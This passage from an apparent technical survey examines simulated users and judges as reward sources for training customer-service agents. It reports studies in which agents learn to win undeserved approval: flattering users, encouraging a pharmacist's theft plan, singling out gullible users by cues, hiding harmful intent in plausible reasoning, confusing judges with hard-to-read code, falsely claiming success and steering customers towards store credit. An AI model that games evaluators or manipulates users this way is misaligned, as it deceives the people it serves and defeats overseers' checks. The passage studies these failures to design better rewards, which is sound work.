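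That largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from 61.3% to 75.4% on a deliberately difficult set of travel and restaurant goals. On the τ-bench shop tasks, the same model gained only 1.2 points. The tracking method supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the models may partly have learned to score well with the tracker. People who labelled 30 conversations by hand agreed with the tracker on 85.7% of statuses.

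### Choosing the moment

When the simulated user gives a verdict after every turn, the agent gets feedback even if it rarely completes the whole task. This is useful in long conversations, where a single score at the end does not show which messages helped. But a verdict given in the fourth turn cannot reflect a refund that fails in the sixth. And if each score starts from the previous one, an early misjudgement carries through to the final score.

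The simulated user can also give its verdict as it ends the conversation, for example by using one marker for success and another for failure. This needs no extra model call, and the verdict may reflect reactions that the user never expressed. But the model has to decide in the same step whether to end the conversation and whether the user's goal was met, after many turns of polite conversation with the agent.

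A new model call can also give the verdict after the conversation ends. It receives the original goal, the transcript, and any evidence such as an account page. The same model can play the user and then give the verdict in this fresh context. Qian and colleagues separate the two roles in an environment where the agent has to discover what a vague request leaves out. One call writes the user's reply without access to the list of missing details. Another receives that list and marks the details that the agent's question addressed. The reply call uses a sampling temperature of 0.7 for natural variety, and the evaluation call uses 0 for consistency.

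For tasks like the kettle, a fresh context is the best of these choices. The judge reads the original goal alongside the questions, and the developer can add evidence and policy information that would have spoiled the conversation. This requires another call and doesn't remove drift completely, because the transcript still shows the customer happily accepting store credit. The instructions should give the original goal and its listed substitutes precedence over anything the customer agreed to later.

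### Early and missing endings

The conversation has to end at the right time, whoever gives the verdict. If the simulated user leaves before mentioning a refund that is part of its goal, the agent cannot know about it. Judging the agent on the full goal then penalises it for the user's omission, while judging it only on what the user asked for counts an incomplete task as a success. If the user leaves after the agent promises a refund but before it calls the tool, and the stop signal counts as approval, the agent is rewarded without having issued the refund.

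A conversation that reaches the length limit without an ending has no stop-signal verdict, so the developer has to choose a default. Suppose the simulated user approves 90% of completed tasks and 40% of failed ones when it ends the conversation, but fails to end half of all conversations, whatever their outcome. If a missing ending counts as 0, the approval rates fall to 45% and 20%, and the gap that drives learning shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. If it counts as 1, the agent earns full reward by prolonging the conversation until it reaches the limit. If the developer discards these episodes, an agent that is about to fail can avoid a bad verdict by stalling.

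Current models often fail to end conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 simulated users on 2,000 goals taken from real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, instructed to play the user, ended 49.8% of its conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 21.8%. Qwen3.5-9B ended 91.1% but conveyed only 79.2% of the sub-goals on average, so it ended at least some conversations too early.

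Gul and colleagues trained their own simulated user, UserLM-2.0, from Llama-3.1-8B with this reward:

r = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

Quality is 0 if the user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that a language model judge finds in the user's messages. The judge has a detailed list of sub-goals, while the user gets a more abstract description, so the user cannot get full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions. Naturalness is 1 if a separately trained classifier labels the messages as written by a real person, and 0 otherwise.

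The termination reward is +0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends earlier, and 0 if it never ends. The totals below are for a user that has four sub-goals and passes the quality and naturalness tests.

| What the user does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Conveys three sub-goals and ends | 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55 |
| Conveys three and never ends | 0.75 + 1 + 0 = 1.75 |
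| Conveys four and never ends | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.00 |
| Conveys four and then ends | 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.20 |

Training a simulated user to state its whole goal evidently does not teach it when to end the conversation. UserLM-2.0 conveyed 88.0% of the sub-goals and ended 82.8% of its conversations. A version that Gul and colleagues trained without the termination reward conveyed 90.4% of the sub-goals but ended only 32.6% of its conversations.

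The termination reward has a serious limitation for judging success, because it depends on what the user has asked for and not on what the agent has done. A kettle customer that requests the exchange and the refund in its first message could leave in its second and collect the full 0.2 before the agent has called any tools. This mattered less for Gul and colleagues, whose conversations involved no tools. For an agent that acts on a database, the reward should depend on whether every request has received a final answer, either a completed action or a refusal. Developers should also collect the verdict in a separate call after every conversation, including those that reached the limit, so that they get one even when the user sends no stop signal. An agent may still learn to make users end conversations early.

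### Choosing the form of the answer

A yes/no verdict is easy to collect and to compare with a state check, and it prevents the model from giving a noncommittal middle score. Its weakness is that one answer has to cover the whole task. If the kettle customer is asked whether the agent took care of its request, it can reasonably answer yes because of the completed exchange and the friendly tone, even with an account page in front of it that shows no refund. The training record then contains a 1 and doesn't show which part of the task was missing.

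Scales can record partial progress, and they suit goals with no clear endpoint, such as comforting someone. But small differences on a scale may mean little, and training can magnify them. If four attempts get 80, 80, 80 and 84 out of 100, the average is 81 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. Algorithms that divide by the standard deviation then assign advantages of −0.58 to the first three and +1.73 to the last, the same as if three attempts had failed and one had completed the task.

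A checklist asks about each part separately. For the kettle, the judge could receive the original goal, the transcript and the account page, together with this form:

| Question | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the account page show the exchange the customer asked for? | Yes: +0.5 |
| 2. Does it show 25 dollars refunded to the card? (Store credit counts as no.) | Yes: +0.5 |
| 3. Did the agent claim to have done something that the page does not show? | Yes: −0.25 |
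| 4. Did the customer leave before the agent could respond to every request? | Yes: set the episode aside for review |

The next table applies different verdicts to the four attempts at the kettle task, assuming that the single question gets the answers just described.

| Attempt | Single yes/no question | Both parts required | Form above | Advantage with the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange and refund done | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.56 |
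| Refund failed, agent claims success | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Refund failed, agent admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| Order not found | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

With the single question, the verdict doesn't show that the refund failed in the second attempt. Requiring both parts shows the failure but gives the honest and dishonest agents the same reward. The form gives them different rewards, but it also awards half a point for the exchange alone, which could lead an agent to neglect refunds if they are much harder to complete. The point values are only illustrative. To fill in the form, the judge also needs the account page, because with only the transcript it would have to answer the second question from the agent's own claim.

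### Who does the scoring in published systems

Published training systems differ in how much of the reward they leave to the model that holds the conversation.

| Task | Does the conversing model score? | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Yes | Its own emotion, after each reply |
| Persuasion | Yes, in the same call as its reply | Its own agreement with a claim |
| Clarifying a vague request | No, a separate call scores | Which missing details the agent asked about |
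| Shop and airline tasks | No, τ-bench's evaluation scores | Nothing |
| Coding and research | Partly | The effort of answering questions, and most of the preferences |

In Wang and colleagues' emotional-support system, the conversing model has the most control. Each simulated person has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. Before each reply, the model reasons about how the agent's message would make this person feel and updates the emotion score, whose final value sets the reward. A conversation ends after ten turns, or earlier if the score falls to 0, so every conversation gets a verdict even if the user never says goodbye. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning. The reasoning makes the score easier to inspect, but nothing outside the simulated user confirms that the score is right.

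Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter simulated user, which accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies instead of 52.4% and revealed less about its feelings. Agents trained with it did worse. An agent that reasoned before replying scored 66.4 on the benchmark, compared with 79.2 after training with the ordinary user. An agent without this reasoning step scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Agents trained with the ordinary user also did better when tested with the strict one. They suggest that a very demanding user gives a weak agent too little feedback to learn from. A checklist that rewards only complete success carries a similar risk, because every attempt in a group may fail it.

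In the persuasion environment from Qian and colleagues, a single call returns the user's reply and its current position on a seven-level scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The reward for a turn is the number of levels the user moved towards disagreement, divided by 6. Because the agent's task is to change the user's position, the developer cannot tell persuasion from mere compliance by checking the position against the user's original goal. The results give some reason to doubt that the reward measures persuasion. GPT-4o-mini, with no training in these environments, scored 0.53, the same as an 8-billion-parameter model trained in them, while the generally stronger GPT-4o scored 0.38.

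Qian and colleagues also compared two ways to combine the rewards r_t from the separate turns into one score for the conversation:

R_sum = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

R_discounted = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 is worth 0.64 in the third turn and 0.21 in the eighth. Over eight environments, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 with discounting and 0.508 with the plain sum. On the shop and airline tasks, the plain sum worked slightly better for this model (0.212 compared with 0.182) but worse for the 4-billion-parameter one (0.133 compared with 0.200). Discounting also gives an agent a reason to skip a question that takes up a turn, such as asking the customer to confirm a refund, so it is risky where the shop's rules require confirmation.

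Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, let the simulated user judge how the agent treated it and leave the task itself to other checks. Their agent receives a vague request, for instance to fix a software bug, and can question a user that has the precise version. The reward is

R = R_task + R_effort + R_preference

R_task compares the result with a known answer. For R_effort, the simulated user classifies each question by how hard it would be to answer. The agent gains 0.05 if every question was easy, but loses 0.1 for each question the user could not answer from the precise request and 0.5 for each that would have required extra work from the user, such as inspecting code. R_preference adds 0.05 if the agent followed the user's stated preference about how to interact, and subtracts a penalty for violations. Fixed rules judge 6 of the 20 preferences,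 and the simulated user judges the other 14.

The two bonuses together come to 0.1, while a fully correct result earns 1, so pleasing the user cannot make up for failing the task. For a 36-billion-parameter model, training on the full reward raised the average over task success, effort and preferences from 45.3 to 62.0. Training on R_task alone left the average at 45.0 and made the agent worse at following preferences. On the coding task, adding the user's judgements lowered the task score only slightly, to 56.3 from 56.8 with task-only training.

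Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 coding tasks. The participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall and the original model 3.45. The two solved nearly the same share of problems (71% and 70%), so the higher rating came mostly from the interaction. But the trained agent also asked more high-effort questions than the original model, even though training had penalised such questions heavily. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the effort the simulated user estimated and the effort real people experienced.

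## Recognising approval won by flattery, pressure or confusion

An agent can also win approval for a failed task without making a false claim, so a check for lies would not catch it. Suppose the kettle exchange goes through, the refund call returns an error, and the agent never says that it issued the refund. It might compliment the customer and agree with every complaint about the shop, or keep asking whether everything is settled. It might send eight accurate paragraphs about how card networks process credits, in which the failed refund is easy to miss. Or it might suggest that store credit would be more convenient.

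| Route to approval | Why a language model may give way | Sign in the transcript | Measurement | Has training on a simulated user's feedback produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement | Its verdict mixes how pleasant the conversation was with whether the task got done | More praise and agreement, but no more completed tool calls | Change in the verdict when neutral wording replaces the praise | Yes, in conversations without tools |
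| Pressure to confirm or close | It tends to go along with what the other party asks | Repeated requests to declare the matter settled | Difference between the verdict at closing and a fresh one on the original goal | No, inferred from related settings |
| Confusing explanations | It cannot check the details and may take length for thoroughness | Long or technical messages after a failed call | The user's account of what was done, compared with the database | No, but seen with a separate model judge and with people |
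| A smaller goal | It adopts the agent's latest proposal as what it wants | The agent offers a substitute before trying the original request | Share of approved episodes with an unmet part of the original goal | Yes, in the booking experiment |

To show that one of these routes affects approval, a developer has to compare verdicts on the same outcome. A higher approval rate in friendly conversations isn't enough evidence, because the agent may be friendlier with easy-going customers who would have approved anyway. A better test is to have another model rewrite the agent's messages in a neutral tone, with the facts unchanged, and then ask for the verdict again. Suppose the simulated user approves 45% of failed episodes as written and 25% after the rewrite, while its approval of completed episodes only falls from 90% to 88%. The original tone then raises average reward by 0.20 after a failure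 and 0.02 after a success, which reduces the reward advantage of completing the task from 0.63 to 0.45. This test probably understates the effect, because the customer's delighted replies are still in the transcript.

To help distinguish confusion from other causes of undeserved approval, the developer can ask the simulated user, in a separate call, which actions the agent completed. If it says the refund went through when it didn't, the agent's explanation probably confused it. If it says the refund failed but approved anyway, the cause is more likely to be tone, pressure or a changed goal.

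### Flattery and agreement

The best evidence for this route comes from two other environments in the study by Williams and colleagues, which used the same training method as their booking assistant. In the first, therapy-talk, a simulated user describes a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and the agent writes one reply. In the second, the user asks a political question whose wording reveals an opinion. The simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that supported what they wanted or believed.

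The agent learned to support the simulated users. One of them, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more. The trained agent praised the plan as clever and called the theft a loan. On political questions, the starting model already agreed with users a good deal, and training extended this to the most extreme views.

Neither environment had a task to complete, so the ratings measured satisfaction. Williams and colleagues also deliberately made the simulated users like encouragement. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will find and use such a weakness, but not whether an ordinary simulated customer has one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists agreement with the agent's errors as a common fault of simulators that nobody has adjusted to match real users, and warns that agents can exploit it.

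The form of the rating probably made agreement easier to learn. Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the rating model gave it, instead of using the single number the model would have written. A slightly warmer reply could therefore raise the reward even if the most likely rating was still 7. A yes/no verdict taken at temperature 0 would not change until the agent had pushed the user from no to yes.

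### Targeting the users who give way

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would discourage flattery if most users disliked it. They made only some of the therapy-talk users susceptible, giving them background notes which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. With only 2% of users susceptible, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

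A short calculation shows why so few are enough. Let q be the probability, given what the agent has read, that a user is susceptible. Encouragement gains g rating points with a susceptible user and loses l points with anyone else, so it pays on average when

q × g > (1 − q) × l, or q > l / (g + l)

If the gain and the loss are equal, encouragement raises the agent's expected reward only when q, the share of users who are susceptible, exceeds 50%. For an agent that treats everyone alike, q is 2%, so it earns more by behaving well. But suppose a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. Among users with that phrase, q is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%, so the agent earns more by encouraging them.

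An agent can learn to pick out susceptible users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues replaced the character notes with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The agent learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes, possibly because a label like "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the agent could only tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

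This matters for simulated customers because developers usually give them varied personalities, and an agent has many turns in which to work out which one it is talking to. An outside judge that only reads the transcript reveals less about itself to the agent. A low average false-approval rate can also hide the problem. If one personality makes up 2% of customers and approves 90% of failures, while all the others approve 10%, the average is 11.6%. The developer has to compute the rate for each personality separately, with enough failed episodes to estimate it for the rare ones.

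Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in public datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. This safety data had little effect on therapy-talk even when it made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the two kinds of data rarely conflict, so an agent can behave well on ordinary safety examples and still encourage the few users who reward it for doing so.

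Filtering helped more, but not reliably. In therapy-talk and on political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations before training, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

They then ran three public tests on the trained agents. The first measures how much a hint about what the user believes changes the agent's accuracy on quiz questions. The second checks whether the agent's comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution become more positive when the user claims to like the work. The third scores the agent's sentence completions for toxicity. Even when every user in training had been susceptible, the scores often didn't change. When only 2% had been susceptible, the scores were no different from the starting model's. Adding safety data improved some agents' test scores, but their behaviour in therapy-talk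 stayed much the same.

Standard tests detected the change less often than Williams and colleagues had expected, given that the harmful behaviours carried over from one training environment to another. A quiz question contains none of the cues that the agent had learned to respond to, so a test for a refund agent should use the same kinds of customer and request as its training. Language-model judges recognised the open encouragement in therapy-talk conversations but often missed subtler steering.

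Reading the agent's reasoning was a poor way to detect manipulation. Williams and colleagues had an agent trained with 10% susceptible users write out its thoughts before replying. The agent almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a developer skimming its reasoning for bad intentions could easily have been reassured.

### Pressure to confirm or close

An agent that repeatedly asks whether the customer is happy now may win approval because language models tend to go along with requests. Most models that play customers were first trained as helpful assistants, and they may accommodate an agent as they were trained to accommodate people. The risk is greatest when the simulated user's stop signal also counts as approval, because a single compliant message then ends the conversation and gives the agent its reward.

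The evidence here is indirect. In a third environment from Williams and colleagues, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings. The agent learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead far more often. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, including shoppers reading product descriptions, and found that small gains in persuasion came with sharp increases in deception. The descriptions also made real people more likely to buy, so the effect was not specific to one simulator. Both studies show that training can teach a model to influence a simulated user's decision, but in neither study was that decision about whether a task was complete.

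The sign to look for in a transcript is the agent asking the user to declare the matter settled, especially while a tool call is still outstanding. An example is asking for a third time whether there is any reason not to close the case. Counting all the agent's questions would be misleading, because some are part of the task. Shops often require the customer's consent before a refund, so the agent may need to ask, "Shall I refund 25 dollars to your card?"

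A developer can test for pressure by comparing the simulated user's verdict at closing with a second verdict from the same model, given the original goal in a fresh context. If, for example, the model withdrew 40% of the approvals that followed repeated requests to close and 10% of the others, the difference would suggest pressure. The developer would need to compare episodes with the same outcome, though, because agents may also press harder when they have failed.

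### Explanations the user cannot follow

A language model acting as a judge can mistake a long reply for a careful one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes this in training against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that served as the judge. The replies grew very long, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless clarifying questions and became excessively polite. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits but led to others. All of these habits worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, which was not used in the training. The judge was separate from the conversation and there was no task with tools. It is reasonable to infer that training on a simulated customer's verdict would produce the same behaviour, but this still needs testing.

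*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterpart experiment with human judges. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Thirty-five recruited readers then judged whether the story answers were correct, with three minutes per question and access to the text. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes and the option to run their own tests.

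For the stories, one reward came from a model trained on judgements about this kind of question, and another came from a model trained on general preferences between chatbots. Programs received a reward if they passed the problem's two easiest tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people's judgements changed a great deal.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
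|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a different mix of failures. People also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise didn't happen because they stopped trying.

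The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself halfway through. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People couldn't follow the code, so they relied on a few simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a person's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but tended to fail the first test that a person wrote.

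The reward for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Training on it still taught the model to get faulty programs past people. A simulated user could have the same problem, because it can agree well with people across a whole set of outputs and still make mistakes that the model will learn to exploit.

A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the code cut them to 482 during training. For most questions, the model never received the part that contained the answer, and the reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the models gave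 the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The three, including Carroll, who had also co-written the therapy-talk study, do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward. This time they used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave the full story to both the agent and the reward model. Correctness rose with the reward. When they cut the story again and kept the other changes, correctness was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, though they found that the code had also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

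In a reply published with the critique, the original team argued that cutting long texts is common in training and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people without time to check it. The paper had mentioned neither choice and had presented its set-up as standard practice, so the critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The measurements on people are still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The flawed set-up also resembles the kettle customer's position, because in both cases the judge rewards an account of facts it cannot see. But the story model usually couldn't have known the right answer, so it could only try to persuade the judge, whereas a refund agent can often earn approval by issuing the refund. The experiment therefore probably overstates how strongly training would push such an agent towards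 confusing explanations. The push should be strongest on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

### Talking the user into a smaller goal

The booking agent that learned to question the user's plans is the clearest observed case of this route. A customer service agent could exploit goal drift in a similar way, by proposing store credit before it tries the card refund.

The refund example from earlier shows how large the incentive can be. An honest agent whose refund tool works 70% of the time earned 0.695 on average. Suppose that store credit always works, that the customer accepts it 80% of the time when the agent offers it first, and that customers who accept approve 95% of the time. If the customer declines, the agent tries the card refund as before. Offering credit first then earns

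0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.695 = 0.899

The agent tells the truth throughout, but the reward rises by almost 30% while the share of customers who get 25 dollars back on their card falls from 70% to 14%.

The order of events in a transcript helps distinguish steering from a sensible fallback. An agent that tries the refund, reports the error and then offers store credit is helping, while one that offers store credit before trying the refund is avoiding the task, unless the shop's rules allow this. The developer can count how often each happens during training, and can also measure the share of approved episodes that leave part of the original goal unmet, after allowing for the substitutes listed in advance.

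### When the user is merely predictable

An agent can exploit a simulated user even when the reward doesn't depend on that user's judgement. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent on customer-service tasks with a state check as the reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the customer's replies were nearly the same each time in the first run and varied more in the second.

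The training reward rose faster and reached a higher level with the predictable customer. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked on the shop tasks after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The same agent's scores stayed stable with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, as the customer, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the decline.

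Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or more favourable replies from its simulated customer. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the agent had grown used to one way of talking and coped badly with another. Either way, this is not evidence of false approvals, because the agent reached the required database state in training and the customer's opinion played no part in judging success.

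The danger would probably be greater if a predictable customer also judged success, since a phrase that won undeserved approval once would win it nearly every time. More varied replies gave some protection in this experiment. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 earned less reward in training than the other agent. But its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually became the higher of the two, so choosing an agent by training reward would have selected the worse one.

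## Giving the verdict to a separate judge that sees the records

More varied replies make a simulated customer harder to exploit, but they don't help it find out whether the refund went through. A developer can leave the customer as uninformed as a real one and give the verdict to a privileged judge, which reads the shop's records after the conversation has ended. For the kettle task, the two models and the agent would have this information:

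| Information | Simulated customer | Agent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's goal and personal details | Yes | Only what the customer tells it | Yes |
| The shop's rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and their results | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right outcome, worked out in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Changes to the database | No | Only what its tools return | If available |

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) divided the information in 208 shopping and payment tasks in much the same way. The researchers had no real database, so they used language models to simulate the tools and another model to track what the database would contain. The judge compared the final database record and the conversation with the expected result. It then reported whether the agent had completed the task, failed through its own error, or failed because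 of the customer's error.

In these tests, customer errors spoiled 3.55% of conversations with a cooperative customer and 5.50% with a vague one. A developer could drop those episodes, but if the judge blames the customer too readily, an agent could avoid a bad verdict by confusing the customer into making a mistake.

Chuang and colleagues used the verdicts to select training examples. Their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent attempted 157 tasks ten times each, and they fine-tuned it on the 1,078 conversations that the judge approved. Its success rate on new tasks rose only from 65.6% to 67.1%. Training on approved conversations from GPT-5, a stronger agent, raised it to 77.3%. The same judge graded these results, but the agent trained on GPT-5's conversations still scored higher when Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them.

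### Keeping the judge's information out of the conversation

The judge's private information must not reach the customer during the conversation, and the agent must not be able to write its own claims into the records the judge relies on.

Suppose the developer tells the simulated customer the correct outcome, including the catalogue number of the replacement kettle. An agent that can't find the product may ask the customer for the number, and a helpful model playing the customer may supply it, although no real customer would know it. The agent then earns the reward without searching the catalogue, and training teaches it to ask for hints.

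Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, measured this kind of leak in tasks where an agent writes database queries for a user with a vague request. The simulated user holds the reference query so it can explain what it meant. On a test set of 2,100 questions, ordinary simulated users mishandled up to 67.4% of those they should have refused, such as attempts to get the solution. Splitting the work between two model calls lowered this failure rate to as little as 2.7%. The first call sorts the agent's question into a permitted category or marks it as out of bounds, and the second writes a reply that fits the category.

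The restricted user also gave results closer to those with people. When human experts played the user for seven agents on 100 tasks, the agents' success rates correlated at 0.84 with their rates under a restricted GPT-4o user and at 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary one. Seven agents are too few to be confident about the difference.

The model that writes the restricted user's replies still has the reference query and could leak it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) avoids this risk by not giving the simulated user the preferences that the agent has to infer. The simulated user gives only minimal feedback and predefined answers.

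A customer can also leak information without stating it. In the mathematics tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user has the reference answer and must not reveal it, but it may name a wrong step, and the rule for ending the conversation depends on the answer. If the conversation continues, an agent could infer that its answer is wrong. Similarly, if the kettle customer left only once the judge had found a refund, the agent would know to try again as long as the customer stayed. The judge should therefore start after the conversation ends.

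The barrier can still let the simulated user see what a real customer could check. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated user can check whether the agent's claims are true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that false claims of success made up 3% of failures on those tasks, compared with 45% on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the user's ability to check may not fully explain the lower rate.

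The agent can also get its own words into the records through free-text fields. An agent that can attach a note to an order can write "refund completed" there, and a careless judge may treat this as a fact. The log should mark which text the agent wrote and which the shop's software produced.

The PayPal system is more exposed to this problem because a language model writes the tool results after reading the agent's request. A request worded as if the shop had already approved the refund might get a favourable result. The model that tracks the database also reads the whole history, and human reviewers found it correct on 92% of 50 state changes. Chuang and colleagues did not report such exploitation, but their agent learned only from a fixed set of approved conversations. An agent that trained against the system for many rounds would have more chances to discover which wording works.

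### Comparing raters with and without the records

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon made the most direct measurement of how much the records help. They tested a common way to choose between versions of an agent before release, in which simulated customers talk to each version and a language model scores the transcripts. They ran 14 models from six providers, most of them at two temperatures, on the 114 shop and 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. This produced 25 agent configurations and about 3,700 conversations, averaging 31 messages and 8.6 tool calls each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers, and the benchmark's own evaluation determined which tasks had succeeded.

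They compared three kinds of rater, all using a scale from 1 to 7:

- A judge with the records read the customer's goal and the full transcript, including tool calls. Its instructions described an operations supervisor deciding whether the agent was safe to release, and put compliance with the shop's rules first and completion of the task second.
- A model without the records played an ordinary shopper. It read only the spoken messages and rated how the conversation felt.
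- A panel of three people also read only the spoken messages, for 150 of the conversations. They did not know the outcome or which agent they were rating, and their instructions asked about the feeling of being served.

Bodhwani and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as approval. They also reported the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the scores separate completed tasks from failed ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen completed conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three completed conversations score 7, 6 and 3, and two failed ones score 6 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, the completed conversation scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

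| Rater | Failure rate among approvals | Failure rate in the whole sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the records | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| Model without the records | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Human panel without the records | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

Approval by the judge with the records halved the chance that a task had failed, while approval by the panel did not change it. The model without the records did slightly better than the panel at the approval threshold, but its AUC shows that it did not generally score successful tasks higher than failed ones.

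The published counts show that the judge with the records approved 292 of 1,485 failed tasks, a false-approval rate of about 20%, and roughly 53% of the completed ones. If approval were the reward, this gap of 0.33 would drive learning. The judge rejected nearly half of the completed tasks, but some of these rejections may be right, because it had to mark down agents that skipped authentication or confirmation. A check of the final state can miss those omissions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an audit by Cao and colleagues that found such procedural violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes.

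The 20.0% and 57.5% in the table come from different samples, so their difference exaggerates the benefit of the records. Bodhwani and colleagues also gave the models' approvals on the panel's sample, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Rater | Approved completed tasks | Approved failed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the records | 33 of 64 (52%) | 30 of 86 (35%) | 17 points |
| Model without the records | 34 of 64 (53%) | 50 of 86 (58%) | −5 points |
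| Human panel | 17 of 64 (27%) | 23 of 86 (27%) | 0 points |

The judge that sees the records still performs best, but by a much smaller margin, and 47.6% of the conversations it approved had failed. One reason may be that this sample appears to come from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately weakened by tight limits on length, steps or errors. The larger set includes weak agents whose failures are probably easier to recognise than those of a fluent model.

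One of the crippled configurations shows what the records add. It had to stop after six steps and completed none of its tasks, but people rated it 4.64 out of 7 on average, higher than most of the working configurations. The model without the records gave it 4.87, while the judge with the records gave it 2.70.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The panel's 57.5% comes from 23 of 40 approved conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 71%. People's approval could therefore be moderately informative or moderately misleading. Leaving out any one of the three raters changed the figure by no more than three points, but this doesn't make up for the small number of conversations. The raters were also told to rate the experience, not the result, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if asked whether the refund went through.

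Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence determines whether an evaluator is reliable. Their design cannot establish this, because the two models also had different instructions. The model with the records had to assess success, while the model without them had to assess feelings. Asking the shopper directly about success might have raised its AUC even without the records.

Another possible weakness is that the benchmark's reward on shop tasks depends partly on a language model, which checks statements about the result after a program checks the database. The model's check changed the outcome in only 113 of 2,537 conversations (4.5%), so its errors can't explain the main result. The airline reward uses no language model, and 62.1% of the airline conversations that the shopper approved had failed.

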